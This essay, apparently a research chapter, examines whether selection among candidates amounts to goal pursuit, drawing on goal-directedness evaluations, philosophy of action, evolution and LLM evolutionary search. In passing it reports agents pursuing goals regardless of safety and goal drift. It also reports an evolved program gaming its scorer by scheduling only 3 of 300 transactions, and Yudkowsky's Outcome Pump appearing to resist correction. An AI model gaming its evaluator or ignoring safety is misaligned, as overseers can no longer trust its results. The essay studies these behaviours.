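A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that a model puts to use:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. A weak model that uses its abilities fully scores 1.

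They tested eight models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate R_c, the researchers first asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. They ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

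Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a stable trait. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

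Whether this measure supports a continuum or a threshold account depends on what counts as the two-door system's ability. If the system can try a door and use the result, it could always find the food, because one miss reveals where it is. GD then rises with N as 1 − 2^(1−N), giving 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for the first four values of N, which is exactly the gap under rewiring. If the system can only pick the best of N blind guesses, it does as well as it can from N = 2 onwards, so it scores 1 for all those values.

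Other tests measure specific failures in goal pursuit. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but all drifted to some extent. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, found the opposite fault in agents that operate a computer. On 90 tasks designed to reveal it, nine models pursued the goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context in 80.8% of cases on average. A single score for goal-directedness would not capture both persistence and good judgement, which are evidently separate.

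*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that divides the continuum into levels for use as governance thresholds. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps a goal within a single context.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's errors are consistent, as they would be if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or vary from one attempt to the next. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and measured the share of error that comes from variation. This share rose in all the tasks and leading models they studied as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

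That finding does not imply that the models became less goal-directed overall. In the two-door system, if one measures error by squared differences, the share of error due to random variation equals the success rate. As selection strengthens from N = 1 to N = 4, both rise from 50% to 94%, and MEG rises too.

One can look inside a system to find out where its success or failure comes from. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls. On average, it chose the best move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but a useless key distracted the model, which picked it up in 17% of runs.

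They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been right if this map had been accurate, so many of its apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been errors about where things were. It is less clear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves, because altering the activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once.

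A probe could also distinguish the two door-openers that MEG fails to tell apart. It could detect information about the food's position in the generator that smells the food, before any selection. It would detect none in the blind generator at any N, because that information enters the system only when a trial succeeds or fails.

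## The objection that filtering is not pursuing a goal

The two-door system passes the causal test when N is at least 2, and its MEG rises with every extra guess. Many people would still hesitate to say that it pursues the food, because it does nothing more if it misses. On this view, selection makes the output depend on where the food is, but that dependence is not enough for pursuit. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued for this objection in different ways, and some versions are much stronger than others.

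### Trying many options or steering along one path

The version of this objection closest to AI research comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*. Demski describes a selection process as one that can produce any of the options it is considering and gets feedback on how good each one is, with only the final output mattering. Simulated annealing, for example, is an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a solution to a problem and measures how good it is. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it cannot go back and try a different turn. Each adjustment affects both the result and the options that remain.

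The two kinds of process also need different measurements. With selection, one can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same set, as the bit count in *Measuring Optimization Power* does. A missile takes only one path, so an observer who wants to know how small a target it hit has to imagine other paths it might have taken.

Demski treats a one-pass filter as the most basic kind of selection, with limited power because it doesn't iterate. The two-door system is such a filter. By the time it opens the real door, it is like a missile that someone has aimed well but that cannot steer.

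In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick draws a related distinction between two ways a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. A filtering process removes every item that does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its local conditions, which changes the conditions for its neighbours, and together these adjustments produce the pattern. Nozick's account of money seems to describe an equilibrium process. People who barter prefer goods that others are likely to accept, which makes those goods still easier to exchange, until everyone trades in the same few goods.

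If a filter destroys every item that lacks some property, we know why all the remaining items have it, but we may not know why any particular item does. In the two-door example, the selector explains why the system usually opens the correct door, but not why the winning guess was "left", because the generator would have made that guess anyway. At N = 4, the output is correct 93.75% of the time, but each guess is correct half the time, as it would be without a selector.

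Nozick takes an example about large organisations from Karl Deutsch and William Madow. If many people advise on many important decisions, some will gain a reputation for wisdom even if everyone advises at random. With 1,000 advisers and ten two-way decisions, about one adviser on average will be right every time. That adviser's next recommendation will still have only a 50% chance of being right. A guess that wins in the two-door system is more reliable, because success in the copy predicts success in the original. But the guess was not an attempt to find food, just as the adviser's random advice was not an attempt to be wise.

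### Guidance and persistence

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it occurs, whatever caused it beforehand. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea against the more common view that actions are movements caused by suitable beliefs and desires. The common view has trouble with cases in which the right beliefs and desires cause the intended result by a strange route. In one case, a man shoots at his enemy, and the shot kills her only because it wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her. He wanted her dead and his shot caused her death, but it would be odd to say he intentionally shot her dead. Di Nucci thinks the man lacked the necessary control.

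An agent can guide a movement without constantly acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a driver who never intervenes because the car is coasting downhill at a satisfactory speed and in the right direction. The driver still guides the car, because the driver is ready to intervene and could do so effectively. Guidance also doesn't require a human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frankfurt's example of a spider, which directly controls its movements as it walks across a table. Unlike the spider, the two-door system has nothing ready to intervene once the selector has chosen.

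Theories of goal-directed behaviour in biology contain a similar requirement. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the account of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who identified two main properties:

- Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points.
- Persistence means that it keeps to its goal despite disturbances, because it makes internal adjustments that compensate for them.

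Nagel's example is the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90%. Besides plasticity and persistence, he required orthogonality, a rather obscure condition meant to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl through simple physical law. Lee and McShea also use plasticity and persistence to analyze teleology. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* discusses their analysis alongside a more demanding account by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that an agent does not just "aim and shoot" but controls its actions flexibly as a situation develops.

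The two-door system has plasticity when N is 2 or more, because selection helps it find the food behind either door and under either wiring. It has no persistence at any N.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, connect goal-directedness with trying, which makes sense only if failure is possible. A lion that always caught its gazelle would not need to try. This condition alone does little to settle whether filtering counts as pursuing a goal, because the two-door system can fail at every finite N, and so can a single random guess. What a system does when it is about to fail or has just failed matters more.

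### A slip at the door

A small change to the example makes the lack of persistence measurable. Suppose that after the system has chosen a door, a slip sends it to the other one with probability 0.2. The trials in the copies give no warning of the slip. The system finds the food if it chose correctly and did not slip, or if it chose wrongly and did. The chance of success is therefore

0.8 × (1 − 2^(−N)) + 0.2 × 2^(−N) = 0.8 − 0.6 × 2^(−N).

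However large N is, this never exceeds 0.8. More guesses make the choice almost perfect, but they have no effect on what happens afterwards.

Now let the system check whether it has found the food. If it has not, it draws N new guesses, selects again and acts once more, with the same risk of slipping. It fails overall only if both attempts fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (0.2 + 0.6 × 2^(−N))²,

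which has a ceiling of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

| Number of guesses per attempt, N | Success with one attempt | Success with a second attempt if the first fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 96.0% |
| No limit | 80% | 96% |

With two guesses and a second attempt, the system does better than a one-shot system with a million guesses. A third attempt would raise the ceiling to 99.2%. The improvement comes from placing the selection inside a loop, where the result of one action affects whether the system acts again.

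The same number of guesses also gives a higher success rate in a loop. Four guesses before a single attempt give 76.3%, two guesses before each of two attempts give 87.8%, and one guess before each of four attempts gives 93.75%. Yet the last system makes no use of the trials and opens doors at random until it finds the food or runs out of attempts.

Selection still helps inside the loop because it reduces the number of mistakes in the real layout. If the system can keep trying indefinitely, random guessing fails once for each success on average. With unlimited guesses before each attempt, the system fails only once for every four successes. This difference would matter if opening a wrong door were dangerous.

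The ceiling of 80% applies only to disturbances that occur after selection and do not show up in the trials. If a fault always sent the system to the door it had not chosen, in the copies as well as in the original, the fault would show up in the trials and the selector would allow for it. Some outputs also have little chance of going wrong after selection. A mathematical proof that passes a computer check is the same proof when somebody reads it, so the selector has tested the final product. The objection is strongest when the selected candidate is an action or a plan that still has to be carried out.

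### Selection without a mind

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It is the limiting case of strong selection, and it selects among complete futures, after any slip has happened. If it were connected to the two slippery doors, with food as the specified outcome, a single random guess would lead to the food every time.

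Without the device, the system would find the food in half of all futures. In 40% of all futures it guesses correctly and does not slip, and in 10% it guesses wrongly but slips to the right door. The device keeps only these futures, so one success in five comes from a wrong guess followed by a lucky slip.

A system can therefore be perfectly reliable without any persistence. In a future that survives the resets, nothing adjusts to correct a disturbance. Either no harmful disturbance occurred or something cancelled it by chance. The wild pigs would pass the device's test just as an accurate shot would. In the essay, the user who wants to get his mother out of a burning building can add a condition that rules out an explosion, but then she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

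This seems to support the objection, since it is hard to say the Outcome Pump is trying to do anything. It also shows how closely a pure filter can imitate an agent. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and it is almost certain to reset any future in which the user presses it. In the story, the user has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls on him. An observer might think the device was resisting correction, although it contains no plan and no representation of what the user is doing. Even if the objection is right and the device is not pursuing a goal, that is no reason to think it is safe.

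Real filters are much weaker, as the ceiling on best-of-N shows, and even the Outcome Pump breaks down if its user specifies something too improbable. But limited power differs from a lack of guidance, and only a lack of guidance would apply to an ideal Outcome Pump.

### Natural selection as agent or sieve

Natural selection is a powerful selector that has no mind. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, describes it as roughly a blind ecological filtration of varying individuals, but notes that biologists often write about it as if it were an agent. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warns that this way of thinking is a trap, because it is useful in some contexts but misleading about the foundations of evolution. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists it had misled. Veit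 sides with Godfrey-Smith and tries to supply examples.

This dispute is partly about organisms and partly about the process that produced them. Okasha argues that Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution is itself directed at a goal but allows its products to be goal-directed. A biologist can say, literally or as a useful shorthand, that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, without attributing any aim to evolution. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) similarly calls natural selection a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things.

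If this is right, strong selection is not enough to make something pursue a goal. But the parallel with the two-door system is imperfect. Natural selection consists of some variants leaving more offspring than others. One can deny that evolution has a goal because this process has no specified outcome, but that reason does not apply to the two-door system, which was built to select for food.

Philosophers of biology also disagree about what selection explains. Elliott Sober compared natural selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room can read at that level, but not why any one of them can. Sober concluded that natural selection explains the make-up of a population, not the traits of its individual members. The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* similarly objects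 that accounts of natural selection explain how traits persist and spread but take their origin for granted.

Karen Neander replied that cumulative selection can help explain individual traits, because earlier rounds change which new variants are likely to appear. The two-door system has only one round, so her reply does not apply to it. But Sober's point may not count for much against the system either, because the question is whether the whole system pursues the food, and the system's output corresponds to the classroom rather than to a child. Selection explains why the output is usually correct. If the food had been behind the other door, the system would usually have output a different guess.

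### The whole and its parts

A simple form of the objection is that the system does not pursue the food because neither of its components does, since the generator guesses blindly and the selector only discards. This does not follow. According to Nagel, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, and no single organ needs to have the goal of keeping the blood at 90% water. Jørgensen and colleagues' result about the actor and the critic supports the same conclusion for artificial systems.

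This reply removes one argument against the claim that the two-door system pursues a goal, but it does not establish the claim. On Nagel's account, the whole system would also need persistence. It lacks this because neither the generator nor the selector, alone or together, does anything to correct the system when it goes off course.

### Whether choosing by consequences is enough

A more ambitious reply is that pursuing a goal requires only choosing what to do because of what it will lead to. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives this view some support. It holds that a system needs signals from its goal at some time, but not necessarily while it is acting. For example, a snake strikes at a frog so quickly that information from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. The paper classifies the strike as purposeful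 but without feedback, and reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback. The two-door system gets its signals from the goal during the trials, before it acts, so its behaviour seems to be purposeful without feedback, like the snake's strike.

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the target is moving, but not always helpful. A machine that overshoots its target and corrects too strongly can swing back and forth in larger and larger movements until it misses. The biologist Ernst Mayr went further and denied that feedback is essential to goal-directed processes. In Okasha's summary, Mayr thought that feedback makes such processes more precise, while their direction comes from an evolved program that encodes the goal.

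People also pursue goals through actions they cannot later correct. Someone who posts a ballot, for example, can do nothing more once it has dropped into the box. A follower of Frankfurt could answer that the person guided their hand to the box, and that what happens next is a consequence of the action rather than part of it. We might look for the same guidance in a version of the two-door system with a robotic arm, whose controller corrects for any bumps on the way to the handle. But the arm corrects its movement towards the chosen door and not towards the food, so it reaches the wrong door just as dependably if the selector has chosen it.

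A snake that misses may strike again, and a voter who hears that their ballot was lost may ask for another. Much of our confidence that they have goals comes from this readiness to try again, even when nothing goes wrong. The two-door system has no such readiness. So a single uncorrected action can be part of pursuing a goal, but the examples give less support than they first appear to for the claim that pursuing a goal requires only choosing by consequences.

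We still risk requiring too much for agency. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly modeled agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Frankfurt's theory began as an account of action, and something can fall short of action in his sense but still have a simpler property worth naming.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* sets a much higher standard, under which even a feedback loop is not enough. On this account, if natural selection has already fixed how an organism responds to each type of situation, the organism does not cause its own behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower does. Agency begins when an organism has to weigh several goals and its inherited responses do not settle what to do. The two-door system would fail this standard with or without a second attempt, because its designer fixed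 both responses in advance. The standard would also exclude much reliable, self-correcting behaviour in animals. It mainly concerns whose decision the behaviour expresses, which is a separate issue from whether a filter can pursue a goal.

### Search inside a controller

Chess programs count against the view that selection and goal pursuit are unrelated. On each turn, a typical program examines a very large number of possible moves and selects the best. Over the whole game it is a controller, because it can make only one move at a time and must respond to the position that results. Demski describes search inside a controller as the best known way to build a very powerful one.

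Both the loop and selection help the program win. The loop lets it respond to what has happened in the game. If it had to choose all its moves before the game began, the opponent's first unexpected reply could ruin the plan. Selection makes those responses good ones. If the program kept responding to the board but chose among legal moves at random, it would almost always lose, so the claim that selection contributes nothing to goal pursuit is too strong.

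Pursuing a goal does not require search, however. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the stage of chess programs. Plants, much like very elaborate thermostats, achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, though no target appears to be stored in any one place. A guided missile may follow its target using fixed formulas, without ever comparing alternatives.

A filter can also select a controller. Suppose that one in 100 of the two-door generator's proposals is a small program, "keep opening doors until you find the food", and that the system is allowed to run it in full. The selector tries each candidate in 50 copies, where slips now also occur. A fixed guess for the right door has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of succeeding in all 50, while the persistent program always succeeds. With N = 500, the candidates include at least one persistent program 99% of the time,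 and the selector then almost always chooses one. The 80% ceiling therefore no longer applies, even though the selector acts only once.

In this version, a pure filter has produced something that persists, much as natural selection has. Raising N helped by making a rare kind of candidate likely to appear. The persistence comes from the loop that the generator wrote into that candidate, and no number of fixed guesses would have produced it.

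The distinction between selection and control is also less clear than it seems in the missile example. Demski considers several definitions and finds exceptions to them. Defining selection by perfect feedback about each option would exclude many search algorithms, which have only noisy estimates. Defining it as a process in which only the final result matters fits natural selection poorly, since natural selection works through organisms that live and die along the way. Demski also suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. The two-door system compares N guesses when seen from inside, but has one chance to open the right door when seen from outside.

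This uncertainty weakens an argument that depends on classifying the system correctly, but it does not affect the slip test. A system that selects among fixed guesses and acts once cannot find the food more than 80% of the time under either description.

### Which versions survive

The objection is strongest when it concerns what happens after the choice. The causal test covers how a system chooses, but not persistence, which is how the system recovers when something interferes with its progress. A system can pass the test without being persistent, and vice versa.

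| System | Chooses differently if consequences change | Recovers after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Single random guess | No | No |
| Two-door system with N of at least 2 | Yes | No |
| Finished thermostat | No | Yes |
| Two-door system with repeated attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat turns the heating back on after someone lets in cold air. But if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on and make the room colder. The two-door system can handle rewired doors but cannot recover from a slip.

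The argument from the parts fails, and so does the claim that selection contributes nothing to the pursuit of a goal. The arguments from guidance and persistence hold. A pure filter over fixed guesses never acquires the ability to keep to a goal through disturbances, at any N, and it does not act in Frankfurt's sense. These arguments rule out one important kind of agency, but not the kind that Kenton and colleagues define.

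Someone who reserves "agent" for systems that persist in pursuing a goal can therefore say that the two-door system never becomes an agent, while someone who counts a snake's single strike as agency can say that the system is an agent from N = 2. Both would agree about what the system does, including that it stays at the wrong door after a slip.

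## What repeated selection, learning and world models add

A pure filter over fixed guesses cannot recover from a slip, however large N is, but the two-door system could recover once it had a second attempt. Perhaps agency begins with a change in a system's structure and has little to do with a larger N. Three such changes are worth examining: the winners of one round can seed the next candidates, results can change the generator, and the system can test candidates in a model before trying any in the world.

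Dennett's ranking of creatures puts similar changes in order:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour from birth, and those whose behaviour suits their surroundings leave more offspring.
- Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also vary their behaviour during life and repeat whatever brought a reward.
- Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try actions out in an inner model, so that a bad idea can fail without killing its owner.
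- Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow tools from their culture, such as words, maps and arithmetic, which help them generate and test ideas.

All four depend on generating and testing. Each of the first two steps up the ladder moves more of the testing inside the creature. The first step shifts some of it from the history of the creature's ancestors to its own lifetime, and the second shifts some to the moments before it acts.

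### When winners seed the next candidates

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a computer program to contrast single-step selection with cumulative selection. The program's target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40. Single-step selection draws whole strings at random and checks each one. At a billion billion draws per second, it would take about 380 trillion years to make as many draws as there are possible strings.

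Cumulative selection starts from one random string, copies it with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target phrase and repeats the process from that copy. Dawkins's program reached the target phrase in tens of generations.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose each copy replaces one randomly chosen character with a random symbol, and the program keeps the parent unless a copy is better. If m characters are wrong, a copy corrects one of them with probability

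(m/28) × (1/27) = m/756.

When m characters are wrong, the chance that at least one of a generation's 100 copies is an improvement is 1 − (1 − m/756)^100. This is 97% for m = 27 and 12% for m = 1. The average waits from m = 27 down to m = 1 add up to about 47 generations, or 4,700 copies. The best of 4,700 independent random strings typically has only six characters right.

The program does not need a large N. With one copy per generation, it needs about 2,900 copies on average, which is fewer in total but spread over many more generations. It does need a score that gives partial credit, because a score that showed only whether the whole phrase was right would not distinguish a nearly correct copy from any other wrong one. For the same reason, cumulative selection adds nothing to the two-door example, where a guess is either right or wrong.

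The example shows that hitting a narrow target is poor evidence of agency. The finished phrase counts as 133 bits by the measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, and a string with six correct characters counts as 11, yet the program that finds the phrase is only a few lines long. Repetition does give the search some persistence. Later generations repair the damage if somebody scrambles ten characters halfway through, and move towards the new phrase if somebody changes the target. This persistence ends with the search, because a finished phrase cannot repair itself.

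The example does not show that evolution pursues goals. Dawkins warned that it is misleading on this point, because his program compares every string with a distant target, which natural selection does not have.

The change from single-step to cumulative selection can also be gradual. Suppose the program makes 100 copies of a string, redrawing each character at random with probability μ, then keeps the best copy and discards the parent. At μ = 1 every copy is a new random string, and the best usually has about four characters right. At μ = 0.5 the search stalls at roughly nine, and at μ = 0.05 it reaches all 28. Inheritance begins once μ drops below 1, and each winner passes on more as μ falls.

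### Evolutionary search with language models

Several AI systems use cumulative selection with a language model as the source of variation. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch, one of the first, as a way to build on a language model's best ideas. FunSearch keeps a database of working programs, puts two of them in a prompt, asks the model for a new version, and runs and scores the result. It divides the programs into "islands" and periodically replaces the weakest islands with copies of programs from the stronger ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports that FunSearch found a record-breaking set of 512 points for a problem about eight-dimensional grids, though only in 4 of 140 experiments.

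Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop as mimicking natural selection, with the language model introducing variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. The program behind its matrix results developed through 15 successive mutations, so improvements accumulated.

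AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs with their scores, so the generator receives feedback on its past proposals, unlike the generator in best-of-N. The language model itself stays the same.

### Repetition compared with more samples

Such systems generate many candidates, so their success might come from the number of samples rather than the loop. Researchers can check this by removing the loop and keeping everything else the same.

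On a hard combinatorial problem, the FunSearch team compared the full system with a version that always used the original prompt. The full system found the complete solution in two of five runs, while the other version never found it, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run. Two successes against none could easily be chance, but the full system's solutions were also larger on average. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that repeatedly gave the model the same initial program. At equal compute, AlphaEvolve did clearly better on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem.

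Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four problems, and a simple sequential method did so on six. The sequential method generated a set of programs, then generated a new set based on a random selection of those that had run successfully, regardless of score. So some of the benefit of a loop may come from showing the model earlier programs that ran, without selecting them by score.

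The measured advantage of evolutionary search also depends on whether methods are compared by proposals or by tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. For the same number of proposals, evolution uses about six times as many tokens as independent sampling, because each evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and 23% to 28% in the other three.

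All three were on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps improving the result on this problem, while on the other four tasks a fresh sample is almost as good as an edit. The Hamlet phrase is an extreme case of a problem where editing keeps helping. They also note that sampling had levelled off at the largest budget they compared while evolution was still improving, so evolution's true advantage may be greater.

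A loop can also accumulate the scorer's mistakes. On a scheduling task in the same study, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit. Best-of-N would return such a program once, but a loop uses it as a parent for new programs.

These loops are also wasteful. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), about 30% of the lines they add are identical to lines they deleted earlier, and this share grows over time in 118 of 121 runs.

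Designers can introduce repetition by degrees because they decide how to divide a fixed budget between independent starting points and successive rounds. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested a full grid of such divisions and found that the best one depends on the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one starting point was the best with 40. Rounds come in whole numbers, so there is a first repetition, but these results give no evidence that something new begins there.

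### When results change the generator

In the systems above, the language model never changes. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares such a model to a student who makes many guesses at an assignment but can't internalise the ideas behind it. The paper's system, TTT-Discover, generates 512 candidate answers to a single problem, scores them, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this 50 times. It is Skinnerian because its own successes change what it tends to do.

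They compared it with best-of-N and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three used the same language model and 25,600 samples per problem.

| Problem | Best-of-25,600 | Evolution (OpenEvolve) | Learning (TTT-Discover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
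| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |

Learning did best on all three problems, while evolution beat plain sampling on only two. The comparison is a little unfair to evolution, because OpenEvolve's long prompts left the model too little room to finish many of its answers. TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, so its lead comes from learning and repetition together. The gap was much larger on the task of writing fast code for a graphics processor, where TTT-Discover's best program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 5,390 for best-of-25,600 and 1,371 for the fastest human entry.

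We can add learning to the two-door example without any trials in copies. Suppose the system opens one door a day, and the food stays behind the same door overnight with probability 0.9. Whichever door it opens, it finds out where the food was. The next day it returns to that place with probability λ and guesses at random otherwise. After the first day, its chance of success is

0.5 + 0.4λ,

which is 50% with no learning, 70% at λ = 0.5 and 90% at λ = 1. With one guess a day, the full learner does better than the original system with three guesses. But if the food moves at random every night, learning adds nothing, while trials in a faithful copy work as well as before. A step up Dennett's ladder therefore helps only if the past is a guide to the future.

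Learning can be arbitrarily weak, since λ can take any value from 0 to 1 and a designer can adjust a model's weights by as little as they like. It is also hard to say which part of a system has to change for it to learn. *HarnessTTT* (2026) distinguishes systems that adjust the weights of the model doing the task from those that keep the model fixed and edit the prompts and code around it. It trains a separate model to propose such edits. AlphaEvolve's generator changes from the first round if the prompt counts as part of the generator, but never changes if only the weights count.

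The amount of experience used for each update is also a matter of degree. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised programs that play Atari games. In one version it revised the program after a single action and its immediate reward, and in the other after a longer stretch of play. Each version did better in four of the eight games, so more feedback per update doesn't always produce a better player, let alone a clearer case of an agent.

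### Testing candidates in a model first

A Popperian system rejects some candidates without trying them in the world. The original two-door system does something similar with its copies of the layout, but its designer supplies the copies. A creature has to build its own model, which can be wrong.

Suppose the system scores its guesses in a model that shows the food in the right place with probability a. It then finds the food either by following a correct model or by failing to follow a wrong one, so its chance of success is

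a(1 − 2^(−N)) + (1 − a) × 2^(−N).

| Accuracy of the model, a | Success at N = 4 | Limit as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 67.5% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 90% |
| 1 | 93.75% | 100% |

More guesses make the system follow its model more closely, but only a better model can raise the limit. At a = 0.5 the model carries no information about the food, so the degree to which the system has a model is also zero at that point, and it rises smoothly as a increases.

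K-Search, a system for writing fast graphics-processor code, uses a language model in this way. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, argue that ordinary evolutionary search often discards a sound idea because the first attempt at it contains a bug, or because it pays off only after a second change. Their system separates ideas from the code that carries them out:

1. A language model, acting as a world model, lists possible changes and gives each a priority between 0 and 1, before any of them has been tried.
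2. The system takes the change with the highest priority and writes and runs versions of it until several attempts in a row bring no improvement.
3. The world model uses the results to add new ideas, revise the priorities of others and delete the least promising.

In one run, the world model initially contained three ideas. It gave the highest rank to the one it predicted would need a sixteenth as much memory traffic as a rival approach. When this idea worked, the model lowered the rival's priority and eventually deleted it. It also dropped another idea as a starting point but later brought back a version of it to add to the successful design. The best program appeared in round 102.

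K-Search's results were on average 2.1 times as good as OpenEvolve's. The world model may explain only part of this difference, because K-Search also makes repeated attempts at each idea. K-Search is still a clear example of comparing candidates in a model before testing them in the world. The boundary between K-Search and simpler systems is less clear, because a language model that proposes edits in AlphaEvolve has probably also learned something about which edits tend to work.

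### What robust agents must learn

A theorem by Richens and Everitt seems to imply that any system that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have a world model. They prove that one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from such a system's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the outcome used to judge those decisions, including variables the system cannot observe. It specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

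The method is to find the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent has to choose a door without any trials, and the food is on the left with a probability q that we don't know. We tell the agent that, with probability r, someone will move the food to the right. The food is then on the left with probability (1 − r)q, so an optimal agent switches from left to right when this falls below one half. If we see it switch at r = 2/7, we can work out that

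q = 1 / (2(1 − r)) = 0.7.

The agent's choices depend on a probability it never stated. The full proof uses many such mixtures of changes to recover a whole network of causes.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, its switching point gives a less precise estimate of q. If we allow regret (lost chance of finding food) of up to δ, the agent may switch slightly too early or too late, and our estimate of q can lie anywhere between 0.7/(1 + δ) and 0.7/(1 − δ). That range is 0.693 to 0.707 for δ = 0.01 and 0.667 to 0.737 for δ = 0.05. In the general result too, the error in the reconstructed model is proportional to regret when regret is small, and falls smoothly to zero as regret does. The theorem's conclusion is therefore a matter of degree, and it gives no level of regret at which a system starts to have a world model.

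Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

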